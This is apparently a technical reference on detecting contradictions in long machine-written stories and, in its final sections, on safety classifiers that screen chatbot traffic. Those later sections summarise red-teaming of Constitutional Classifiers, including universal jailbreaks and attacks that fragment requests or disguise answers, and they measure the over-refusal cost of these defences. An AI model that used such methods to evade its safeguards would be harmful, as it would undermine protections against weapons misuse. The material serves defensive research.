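A 9,000-word story with 600 sentences has 179,700 pairs of sentences. If the first step extracts 40 passages, the second has only 780 pairs to compare. But the second step can't find a contradiction if the first missed one of the two conflicting passages.

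To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker made 622 reports, of which 550 matched planted errors. It therefore missed 45% of them, and 12% of its reports matched none, although some of those may concern contradictions that Qwen introduced by accident. Two professional web novelists also read the stories. The table shows the 19 types of error and the share of planted errors found:

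| Category | Types of error | Checker | Novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, simultaneous events, effects without causes, faulty causes, abandoned plot elements | 60% | 20% |
| Characters | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities | 61% | 24% |
| World and setting | Basic rules of the world, social norms, geography | 57% | 9% |
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | 63% | 7% |
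| Narration and style | Point of view, tone, changes of style | 35% | 9% |

Some of these errors are not contradictions. An abandoned plot element damages a story's global coherence even if it contradicts nothing else in the story.

The comparison with the novelists is weaker than it looks, because they finished all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story, which left little time for careful reading. The paper also gives two different figures for their overall success, 17.1% in the text and 13.9% in the table. The comparison still supports the claim that quick human reading is a poor way to catch contradictions in long texts.

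Two of the five detections that Li and colleagues print as examples may be false alarms. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says it has been "about six years". Both statements are true if the conversation takes place in 1996. In the other, a narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and recalls a night when it was "alive with anticipation", which could have been before the building fell into ruin.

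### ConStory-Bench: contradictions in long stories

Li and colleagues built the checker to score ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, published in March 2026. The requests fall into four kinds of task:

- **Generation** (751 requests) gives the model only a brief premise.
- **Continuation** (432) gives it the opening of a story.
- **Expansion** (422) gives it a fairly complete outline to fill in.
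- **Completion** (395) fixes the beginning and the end, and the model writes what happens between them.

The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. The table gives it for a selection of the systems, together with the average length of their stories:

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 5,091 |
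| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,949 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 6,237 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,724 |
| LongWriter-Zero (trained for long texts) | 0.67 | 13,393 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 |
| SuperWriter (several writing steps) | 0.67 | 6,036 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| DOME (several writing steps) | 1.03 | 8,399 |
| Doubao 1.6 Thinking | 1.22 | 3,713 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.30 | 3,227 |
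| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.36 | 2,447 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.66 | 1,624 |

GPT-5's score amounts to about one reported error for every eleven stories. The true error rates are probably higher for every system, since the checker missed nearly half of the planted errors. Most systems made more errors per word in the generation task than in the other tasks, perhaps because they had to invent more of the facts.

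Many models wrote much less than requested, and a shorter story has fewer chances for a contradiction. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same checker, therefore considers the error rate together with the length. Li and colleagues add a second measure that divides the number of words by one plus the number of errors and ranks the systems on each request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure because its stories are longer.

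The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may not hold for much longer stories, and Wan and Chen's results show that a judge's reports would be unreliable for those.

Li and colleagues also recorded where the two halves of each contradiction appeared, for seven of the 19 types. On average, the original fact appeared 14% to 24% of the way through the story. For six of the types, the contradiction followed at an average of 34% to 49%, somewhat earlier than the 40–60% given in the paper's text. The average distance between the halves was 31% of the story for geography, 30% for dates, and 23% to 25% for names, quantities, memories and the rules of the world. In a 9,000-word story, those distances are 2,100 to 2,800 words, so a filter that reads 1,000 words at a time would miss most of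 these errors. The seventh type, confusions of point of view, had an average distance of under 5%, so a short window could catch many of them.

All of these scores come from models of 2025 or earlier. Wan and Chen ran 100 of the generation requests on two models from 2026 and counted errors in the same way. When the models wrote each story in a single call, GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 errors per 10,000 words and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 6.2. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate is about 50 times GPT-5's, but scores from the two studies can't be ranked together, and the newer figures don't replace the older ones, because Wan and Chen used a different judge and different instructions. In one of their trials, a small change in the instructions alone nearly tripled the number of reports.

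### FlawedFictions: contradictions planted in human stories

Ahuja and colleagues built their test set, FlawedFictions, from old fairy tales, legends and other short stories written by people. They planted the contradictions in five steps, using GPT-4o for every step except the rewriting, which they gave to GPT-4-turbo:

1. The model divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists facts from the first act and rates how much each matters later. The program keeps facts of middling importance, since changing a trivial fact would alter nothing and changing a central one would ruin the story.
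3. The model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. The program discards stories with more than five changes. It then shows the model the changed lines five times and keeps the story if the model finds a contradiction at least four times.

The fourth step splices whole acts, using the method from the second section of this reference. In one result, the first part describes an old farmer, Eckert, who never spoke of his own affairs. But after he disappears, the villagers exchange theories based on "the personal stories Eckert had shared over the years".

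At least three people then checked each story, and a majority had to agree that the contradiction was real. Of about 300 stories, 207 passed. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unchanged stories, bringing the test to 414. The stories average 731 words. A second set, made in the same way, contains 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words.

The table shows how well people and models could tell whether a story contained a contradiction. The people were nine students of English, who judged 50 of the shorter stories. The share of sound stories flagged can be calculated from the two columns before it, because half of the stories are sound. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

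| Reader | Accuracy | Flawed stories flagged | Sound stories flagged | Accuracy on longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 76% | 64% | 12% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 83% | 31% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check | 74% | 63% | 15% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 73% | 87% | 41% | 54% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 42% | 2% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 45% | 17% | 56% |
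| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 73% | 59% | 53% |

In the second check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed each contradiction it had reported. This halved the false alarms but also removed about a quarter of the correct reports, which makes the filter worse for a system that can sample unlimited drafts. If half of the drafts are flawed, the second check lowers the precision ceiling from 80% to 70%. With o1 as the judge, the ceiling is 63%.

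More reasoning did not help o1, whose accuracy was 71% at low effort and 69% at high effort. On the longer stories, no model did much better than guessing. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how many contradictions a current judge would find, though the types of mistake are probably more lasting.

People mostly overlooked details, whereas models often misread the text. In one tale, a traveller with a white bear stays at the house of a man named Halvor, and the bear chases away the trolls who come every Christmas. A year later, a troll asks whether Halvor still has his "big cat", and he answers that she is at home with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction because the bear had belonged to the traveller, not Halvor, but Halvor is bluffing. The model missed the planted error, in which the trolls cannot find a feast that the household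 has just laid out for them.

Some reports that looked like false alarms were correct. Ahuja and colleagues asked people to review the contradictions that models had reported in unchanged stories. A majority of reviewers accepted 8 of the 37 reported by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of the 17 by o3-mini. The researchers removed those stories before calculating the final scores.

They also ran the second check with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on model-written text. It flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales and at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. It flagged 14% of the shorter stories and between 27% and 53% of their modern retellings, depending on the model. Many of these flags must be false alarms, since the checker also flags sound stories, but the higher rates suggest that the models added contradictions. One summary, for example, kept a dragon's year-long sleep and its pursuit of a prince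 but left out its brothers waking it.

### Whether judges miss what writers miss

One objection to all of these methods is that a model that loses track of a fact while writing may do so again while reading. Different judges make some of the same errors, which makes this plausible. Wan and Chen raise a related concern about their own study, that a judge may favour text from its own model family. Their judge and one of their two writers come from DeepSeek, so they also tested a writer from another company.

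FlawedFictions offers some evidence that finding a contradiction is harder for a model than recognising one. The test includes only planted errors that GPT-4o recognised at least four times out of five when it saw which lines had changed. Without this help, GPT-4o flagged only about half of the same stories. A judge may therefore miss contradictions that it can understand, and a method that directs it to the right passages could recover many of its misses. However, step 5 removed any contradiction that GPT-4o couldn't reliably recognise even with help, so the test can't show how common those are.

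Wan and Chen found that instructions matter a great deal too. They ran one judge twice on the same 20 stories, instructing it to report only contradictions after a marker, and checked every report by hand. The judge found 38% of the confirmed errors when the text had no marker and 91% when every chapter was marked. The first figure is unusually low because the judge couldn't follow its instructions without a marker. Both figures are shares of the errors found in either run, so they exclude any that this judge missed both times.

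The experiments that measured these misses mostly used planted errors, and a model may have more trouble noticing its own accidental contradictions. To test the objection directly, careful readers would have to find the accidental contradictions in stories by several models. Researchers could then compare how many each judge catches in stories from its own model family and in stories from others.

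Li and colleagues found a possible warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They measured two Qwen models' entropy at each token. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In passages with errors, it was 12% higher than in the text as a whole for the larger model and 19% higher for the smaller one. They suggest running an extra check wherever entropy rises above a threshold. But they used a judge, o4-mini, to locate the errors, so the result doesn't show whether entropy also rises at contradictions that a judge misses.

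## Producing drafts that hold together: plans, records, whole-draft scores and repair

A filter that finds contradictions reliably is of little use if nearly every draft contains one, because the system then samples endlessly or refuses. For long texts, the operator has to make coherent drafts more common. The four ways to do this are to plan the text first, keep a record of facts during writing, choose among several drafts by a score for the whole text, and repair faulty passages.

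### What discarding whole drafts costs

Suppose a text has ten passages, and each has a 90% chance of being coherent with everything before it. The whole text is then coherent with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A system that discards each faulty draft and starts over needs about 2.9 drafts on average, or 29 passages. If it checks each passage as soon as it is written and redraws only the faulty ones, it needs 10/0.9, or about 11 passages.

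Part of this saving comes simply from noticing faults early. A system that checks every passage, but starts the whole text again when one fails, needs about 19. The differences grow quickly with length:

| What the system does | Passages written for a text of 10 | For a text of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Discards whole drafts | 29 | 2,706 |
| Starts again at the first fault | 19 | 667 |
| Redraws only the faulty passage | 11 | 44 |

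The last row assumes that the check is perfect and that no early choice leads to a dead end. If the check misses one faulty passage in five, about 20% of the finished ten-passage texts contain a fault. A dead end occurs, for example, when the third passage of a detective story gives every suspect an unbreakable alibi. The next six passages can all be coherent with it, but the last one has to name the murderer, and redrawing that passage won't help. The system has to return to the third passage, and a check on the last one may not reveal that the problem started there.

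### Scoring whole drafts

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, keep the language model as it is and correct its probabilities with a score for the complete text:

P(x) = P_LM(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z

P_LM(x) is the language model's probability for the text x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. E(x) is the energy, and lower energy makes a text more likely. The model is called "residual" because E only has to correct the language model's errors. Rejection sampling targets a special case of this distribution, where exp(−E(x)) is 1 for every draft that passes and 0 for every draft that fails.

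Deng and colleagues learn E by training a classifier to distinguish human continuations of a text from the language model's. The factor exp(−E(x)) is the classifier's odds that a person wrote x. With a perfect classifier, these odds equal the probability of x in human writing divided by its probability under the language model, so the formula gives exactly the distribution of human text.

Computing Z would require adding up every possible text, but sampling doesn't need it:

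1. The language model writes a number of drafts.
2. The classifier reads each complete draft and gives it an energy.
3. The program picks one draft at random, with probability proportional to exp(−E).

If the classifier gives three drafts an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of being human, their weights are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the program picks them with probabilities of 76%, 19% and 5%. As the number of drafts grows, the distribution of the program's picks approaches the target distribution, which wouldn't happen if it always took the draft with the top score.

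In the main test, the language model was given 120 tokens of a news article, and the program chose from 10,000 drafts of the next 40. Raters compared the results with ordinary samples for 333 articles. They preferred the chosen continuation in 56% to 59% of cases when the classifier could relate each token to those before and after it. With a classifier that read only from left to right, the figure was 53%, which could be chance. Raters showed no clear preference for text from a language model about twice the size of the original, so the gain probably didn't come from the classifier's additional parameters alone.

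This supports scoring a text as a whole, but 40 tokens are only about 30 words, so the experiment can't show whether the method would catch a contradiction between two chapters. The classifier also learns whatever distinguishes machine text from human text, which may be repetition or an odd phrase. Deng and colleagues point out that the method only chooses among the drafts it is given, so it needs many drafts if coherent ones are rare.

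A companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), presents the method as a use for classifiers that detect machine-written text. The resampling method of Ahmed and colleagues, described earlier, also weights and redraws complete texts, but it enforces a fixed rule rather than using a learned energy. Sequential Monte Carlo weights drafts before they are finished. For long stories, scoring each passage as the system writes it takes less computation, and this works best if the system has a description of what the passage is supposed to achieve.

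### Planning before writing

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, combined a plan with this kind of scoring to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Their system works as follows:

1. From a short premise, the model writes a setting, up to three characters and an outline with three points.
2. For each point, it writes four passages in turn. Before each one, it receives the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the full text of the previous passage.
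3. It writes several versions of each passage. One classifier scores how well each version follows from the story so far, and another how well it fits the current point of the outline. The program keeps the best version.
4. An editing step looks for contradictions about the characters and corrects them.

Yang and colleagues trained the first classifier to tell the true continuation of a passage from a substitute. They made the training examples by taking real stories and replacing the ending of a passage with text from elsewhere, sometimes from the same story.

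Raters compared the stories with others that the same model had written from only the premise and the most recent text. They judged 60% of the planned stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 46% of the others. Yang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time and compared each reduced system with the full one. Removing the plan lowered the share of coherent stories from 63% to 47%, and removing the choice among versions lowered it from 56% to 42%. Removing the editing step made no significant difference.

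GPT-3 could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time in these tests, so it had no other information about how the story began. The variant without a plan also lost the reminders in step 2, so the 16-point difference reflects the loss of both. Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they may need a plan less.

A plan can bring a story back on course without removing an earlier mistake. In one story's outline, a student travels to the 19th century and falls in love with a man called Jaxon. The text first introduces Jaxon as her friend's fiancé. Later passages return to the outline, and the student falls in love with him, but the engagement stays in the text.

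Many of the system's stories also left out parts of their three-point outlines. *DOC* (2022) addresses this with a more detailed outline and a controller that makes each passage follow its part of the outline more closely. For longer stories, the operator can add more levels to the outline.

For current models, the best comparison comes from Wan and Chen, who gave several systems the same requests for 10,000-word stories. The previous section described their method of counting contradictions near the end of a story. The table shows all the contradictions their judge reported per 10,000 words. These figures are higher than the earlier ones for the same stories because the earlier ones counted each type of error at most once per story.

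| System | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one call | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| DOME: changing outline and graph of facts | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| StoryWriter: plan of events and compressed history | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Fixed outline and running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Fixed outline and structured record | 6.4 | 6.8 |

DOME did worse than no plan, though Wan and Chen ran it on only 20 of the 100 requests because of its cost. Compared with a single call, a fixed outline and a running summary reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's errors by 16% but barely reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. *ConWriter* also found that DOME sometimes increased errors, and suggests that a loosely controlled plan can hinder a model that already plans well by itself.

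An outline helps more clearly with length. When asked for 10,000 words in one call, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length on only 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. A system that works chapter by chapter can reach 100,000 words, but the model then needs information about what it wrote 30 chapters earlier.

### Keeping a record of facts

An outline covers only what the planner thought of in advance. If chapter 4 adds that a character is left-handed, the outline can't stop chapter 20 from contradicting it. A running summary might prevent this, but the model rewrites the summary after every chapter, and each time it may drop a detail that seems minor or change one by accident.

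Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record with three parts. The first holds the current state of each character, including location, goals, knowledge, possessions and injuries. The second lists past events that the outline doesn't mention. The third lists what the story still owes the reader, such as an unanswered question or a promised confrontation. For each chapter, the system goes through these steps:

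1. The model receives the original request, the full outline and the record, but none of the earlier chapters.
2. If it needs an exact detail, it can reread a chapter or search the text.
3. It writes the chapter, and a program rejects the chapter if its length is more than 20% off target.
4. The model may correct a few exact phrases, in this chapter or an earlier one.
5. It updates the record. A character's new state replaces the old one, new events join the list, and promises that the chapter has kept come off it.

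The record stays small. After 100,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it held about 12 characters, 158 past events and 9 open promises.

To test the record, Wan and Chen compared it with a running summary, using identical outlines for both. They used 100 requests at each length up to 50,000 words and 50 requests at 100,000. The table again gives reported contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Length in words | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, record | Luna, summary | Luna, record |
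|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, the record lowered the error rate by 39% for DeepSeek and 23% for Luna. It cost about the same as the summary ($1.32 versus $1.39 per story for DeepSeek). At 10,000 words, it didn't help Luna, presumably because a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short summary.

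The record was only part of the reason. For 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek, removing the record raised the error rate from 8.4 to 9.4, while keeping it but removing the tools for rereading, searching and correcting raised the rate to 9.8. Without the record, the model reread and searched about 53 times per story instead of 31 and still made more errors. An operator should therefore give the model access to the original text as well as the record, since record entries rarely preserve the exact wording.

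At about seven reported contradictions per 10,000 words, a filter that rejects every story with a reported contradiction would still reject nearly all of them. Some of the reports must be false alarms, but even with the record, long drafts contain too many contradictions to rely on rejection alone.

NSTAgent gives the record to the writer but does not separately test the chapter against it. Re3's editing step does test each passage. The model lists facts about each character as attributes and values, such as "occupation: nurse", and a classifier compares a new value only with the old value of the same attribute. This avoids most of the false alarms that come from comparing every pair of sentences. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 200 pairs of a character description and a story, half of them contradictory. Given one contradictory pair and one consistent pair, it scored the contradictory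 one higher 68% of the time, compared with 53% for comparing all the sentences and 50% for guessing. This low accuracy helps explain why the editing step made no difference.

A record can also create false contradictions if it lists a character's belief as a fact. If a detective wrongly believes that the butler is dead, and the record lists the death as a fact, the butler's return looks like a contradiction. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a system that keeps separate entries for facts about the world, each character's beliefs, unresolved developments and possible events. The paper reports better consistency and writing quality with this separation.

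### Repairing single passages

When a check finds a fault in an otherwise good text, the system can rewrite only the sentences involved. It then has to check the whole text again, because a repair can introduce another fault. In the pottery notice, the model could remove the conflict by shortening the workshop from four hours to three, so that it ends when the hall closes at 1 p.m. If the notice also listed lunch at 1:30 p.m., this repair would create a new conflict. A pairwise check needs to compare only the changed sentences with the rest, but a judge that looks for conflicts among several statements has to reread the whole text.

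The model could also change the closing time to 3 p.m., which would make the notice coherent but send people to a locked hall. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one, so the repair needs a source for the right answer, such as the hall's timetable. In fiction, the system can usually keep the earlier statement and change the later one.

Whether repair ends depends on how many new faults it creates. If each repair removes one fault but adds q new ones on average, a text with k faults needs k/(1 − q) repairs. Seven faults take about 9 repairs if q is 0.2 and 14 if q is 0.5. If q reaches 1, repairs no longer reduce the number of faults on average.

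The system in *ConWriter* repairs each scene before it writes the next. It derives three lists from its record: what must be true before the scene, what must be true after it, and what must not happen. The model writes the scene, and the system checks it against the lists. If the system finds a violation, the model rewrites the sentences at fault, with instructions on what to preserve, and the system checks the scene again. The system adds only accepted scenes to the story and the record. If no version passes within the permitted number of attempts, the system omits the scene, which could leave a gap in the plot.

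*ConWriter* compared this with ordinary generation on 20 requests from ConStory-Bench, at three lengths and with three models. The system had the lower error rate in eight of the nine comparisons, and neither method had any detected errors in the ninth. With Qwen3.5-Plus and a minimum of 12,000 words, the rate fell by 51%, from 0.33 to 0.16 errors per 10,000 words. That is a difference of only about three detected errors across 20 stories, from about eight without the system to about five with it. The system's stories were also a third longer on average, which lowers the rate per word. In the continuation task, the system used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

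In a further test, removing the record, the structured check or a measure of the model's uncertainty raised the error rate, but *ConWriter* does not test a version that leaves out only the repairs. The closest comparison is a test of the editing step in Re3, which brought no gain. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's editing tool could fix isolated details but struggled with larger changes and sometimes added things nobody had asked for. Newer models should edit better. In Wan and Chen's system, however, the models used the correction tool at most 2.3 times per 100,000-word story on average, so nearly all of the improvement came from better first drafts of the chapters. There is good evidence that giving the writer a record helps, but much less that repair alone does.

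Repair can also get stuck. With GPT-5, the system in *ConWriter* worked at 3,000 words but did not reliably finish at 6,000 or 12,000. When the check reported many violations at once, the model sometimes left them in place, or fixed them but missed the required length. An operator therefore needs to limit repairs and have a rule for what to do at the limit, such as going back several passages or starting a new draft.

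As with repeated sampling, faults that the check can't detect remain after every round of repair. *ConWriter* used a separate model, o4-mini, to count the remaining errors. An operator can likewise run the final check with a judge that wasn't used in the repairs.

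## Choosing what a classifier reads: the answer alone or the whole exchange

Checks for contradictions look for faults inside a draft. Some harm depends on what the user asked. Consider this answer:

> He leaves at about eight and gets back around six. The side door sticks, so push hard.

The same answer can be helpful if the user asked when to come in and feed the cat, and dangerous if the user asked how to enter the house without anyone noticing. An output-only classifier, which scores the answer without the request, must give both cases the same score. Suppose one in ten of the people who receive this answer is a burglar. Accepting the answer helps every burglar, while rejecting it refuses nine harmless users for each burglar stopped. More training can't change this, because the text is the same in both cases. An exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation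 that led to it, can separate them if the request reveals the purpose.

A classifier that reads only the request can misjudge the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier for answers, gives the example of a user who asks for arson techniques. The answer is safe if it is a refusal or explains how investigators examine fires. A harmless request can also produce a harmful answer if the model gives more information than the user asked for. The labels in HaloGuard 2.0 therefore depend on the answer alone. A companion classifier applies the same written rules to requests, so an operator can compare the two verdicts on one exchange.

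If one classifier reads the request and another reads the answer, the pair can miss harm that appears only when the two texts are read together. A filter that checks the halves of a long document separately can miss harm in the same way.

### How Constitutional Classifiers are built

Much of the published evidence comes from Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed them to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe it, the method has four steps:

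1. The developers write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that names both forbidden and permitted content. Purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, and harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
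3. The developers vary these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers, and add a pool of ordinary harmless text to both training sets.

The permitted categories reduce false rejections. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that a topic such as cyber abuse includes both harmful and legitimate requests, so a list of topics isn't enough for a classifier to separate them. Its rules name permitted contexts, such as journalism and support for victims.

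Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block requests for answers that would make no sense to someone who hadn't seen the request. The output classifier can't judge such answers, so the system depends on the input classifier to prevent them.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting people to attack it. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

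A later version was far more practical. Of 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. It also reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system in a public demonstration in February 2025. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

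Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed, using a sample of prompts from the prototype test. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

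### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that could get past the pair of classifiers. One broke up the request to hide it from the input classifier, and the other disguised the answer, sometimes so well that it made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks often make the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Because the loss varied, attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

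Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then scores the answer together with the request as the answer is generated. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the pair.

For the comparison, both systems were set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Paid attackers then tried to get the systems to answer eight forbidden questions. A serious failure was an attack method that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

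The pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attack queries (18.7 per million), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (8.8 per million). Four of the methods that beat the pair got answers to all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. Only one such method beat the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. On real traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the pair refused 0.073%, so the lower failure rate did not come from refusing more.

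These counts are too small to establish the difference. If the systems were equally secure and every query were an independent attempt, each of the 15 failures would have a 24.5% chance of involving the exchange classifier, which received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries. The exchange classifier would then have two or fewer failures about 25% of the time. This one-sided p-value was calculated for this report from the published counts, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report it. Attackers also reuse ideas that almost work, so their queries aren't independent and the evidence is probably even weaker.

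The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier tests suggested that security depends mainly on the classifiers. A more important difference is that the pair's answer classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers stop more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from size. A cleaner experiment would give the same classifier the answers with and without the requests.

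The answer about the side door proves that reading the request helps a classifier in some cases, but the experiment is only weak evidence of how much it helps against real attackers.

### Screening all traffic cheaply

An operator can reduce the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes to the second stage, the average cost is

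c₁ + e · c₂

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%. On average, the cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything (0.33 + 0.10), and the first stage accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

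A cascade refuses a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, as in the two-stage checks for contradictions.

The final system uses a first stage that takes even less computation, an activation probe. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, or activations, for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier based on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.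 The activations also carry information about both the request and the answer, because the model has already processed the request when it writes the answer.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives a 90% probability of harm and the classifier 20%, the combined probability is 64%. Of a million production queries, about 55,000 reach the second stage, and the system refuses about 500.

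Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, unlike the judging models in Kohli's test. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The test somewhat favoured the combination, because the researchers chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used to measure success, but equal weights did nearly as well.

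The table compares the four systems. The cost is relative to the original pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Serious failures | Attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

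The saving in cost is much better established than the gain in security. The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 queries, but the two-stage cascade's failure rate would produce only 1.7 on average, so this doesn't show that the final system is safer. The one successful attack took 30 hours to find. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and comparing them with the original pair by the calculation used above gives a p-value of about 0.045. That is stronger evidence for reading both sides, but Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the underlying models along the way.

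Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost of the final system at about 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

Google DeepMind found similar savings with requests to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade accepts requests with very low probe scores, rejects those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. It made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has deployed probes based on this work. The study covered only requests, so we can't tell from it whether reading the answer as well would help.

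It did find that probes trained on short requests often fail on long ones. Averaging over tokens is one reason. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a request of 10,000 each score +5 for harm, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless request. One of the new probes instead averages the scores within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which here is +5. The splicing argument, which rules out short windows for global rules, doesn't apply to this probe, because each token's activations can reflect everything before it. The new designs helped with long requests but did not make the system much harder to beat for attackers who adapt to it.

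### What a refusal rate measures

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the two figures come from different traffic and rules, and the 0.38% is only the increase over a model that already refused some requests. The pair of classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own comparison refused 0.073% of production queries, and the final system's 0.050% is about a third lower.

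The refusal rate is low partly because most queries have nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and these accounted for all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of those queries. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. An operator should therefore measure refusals separately for the users most likely to be refused.

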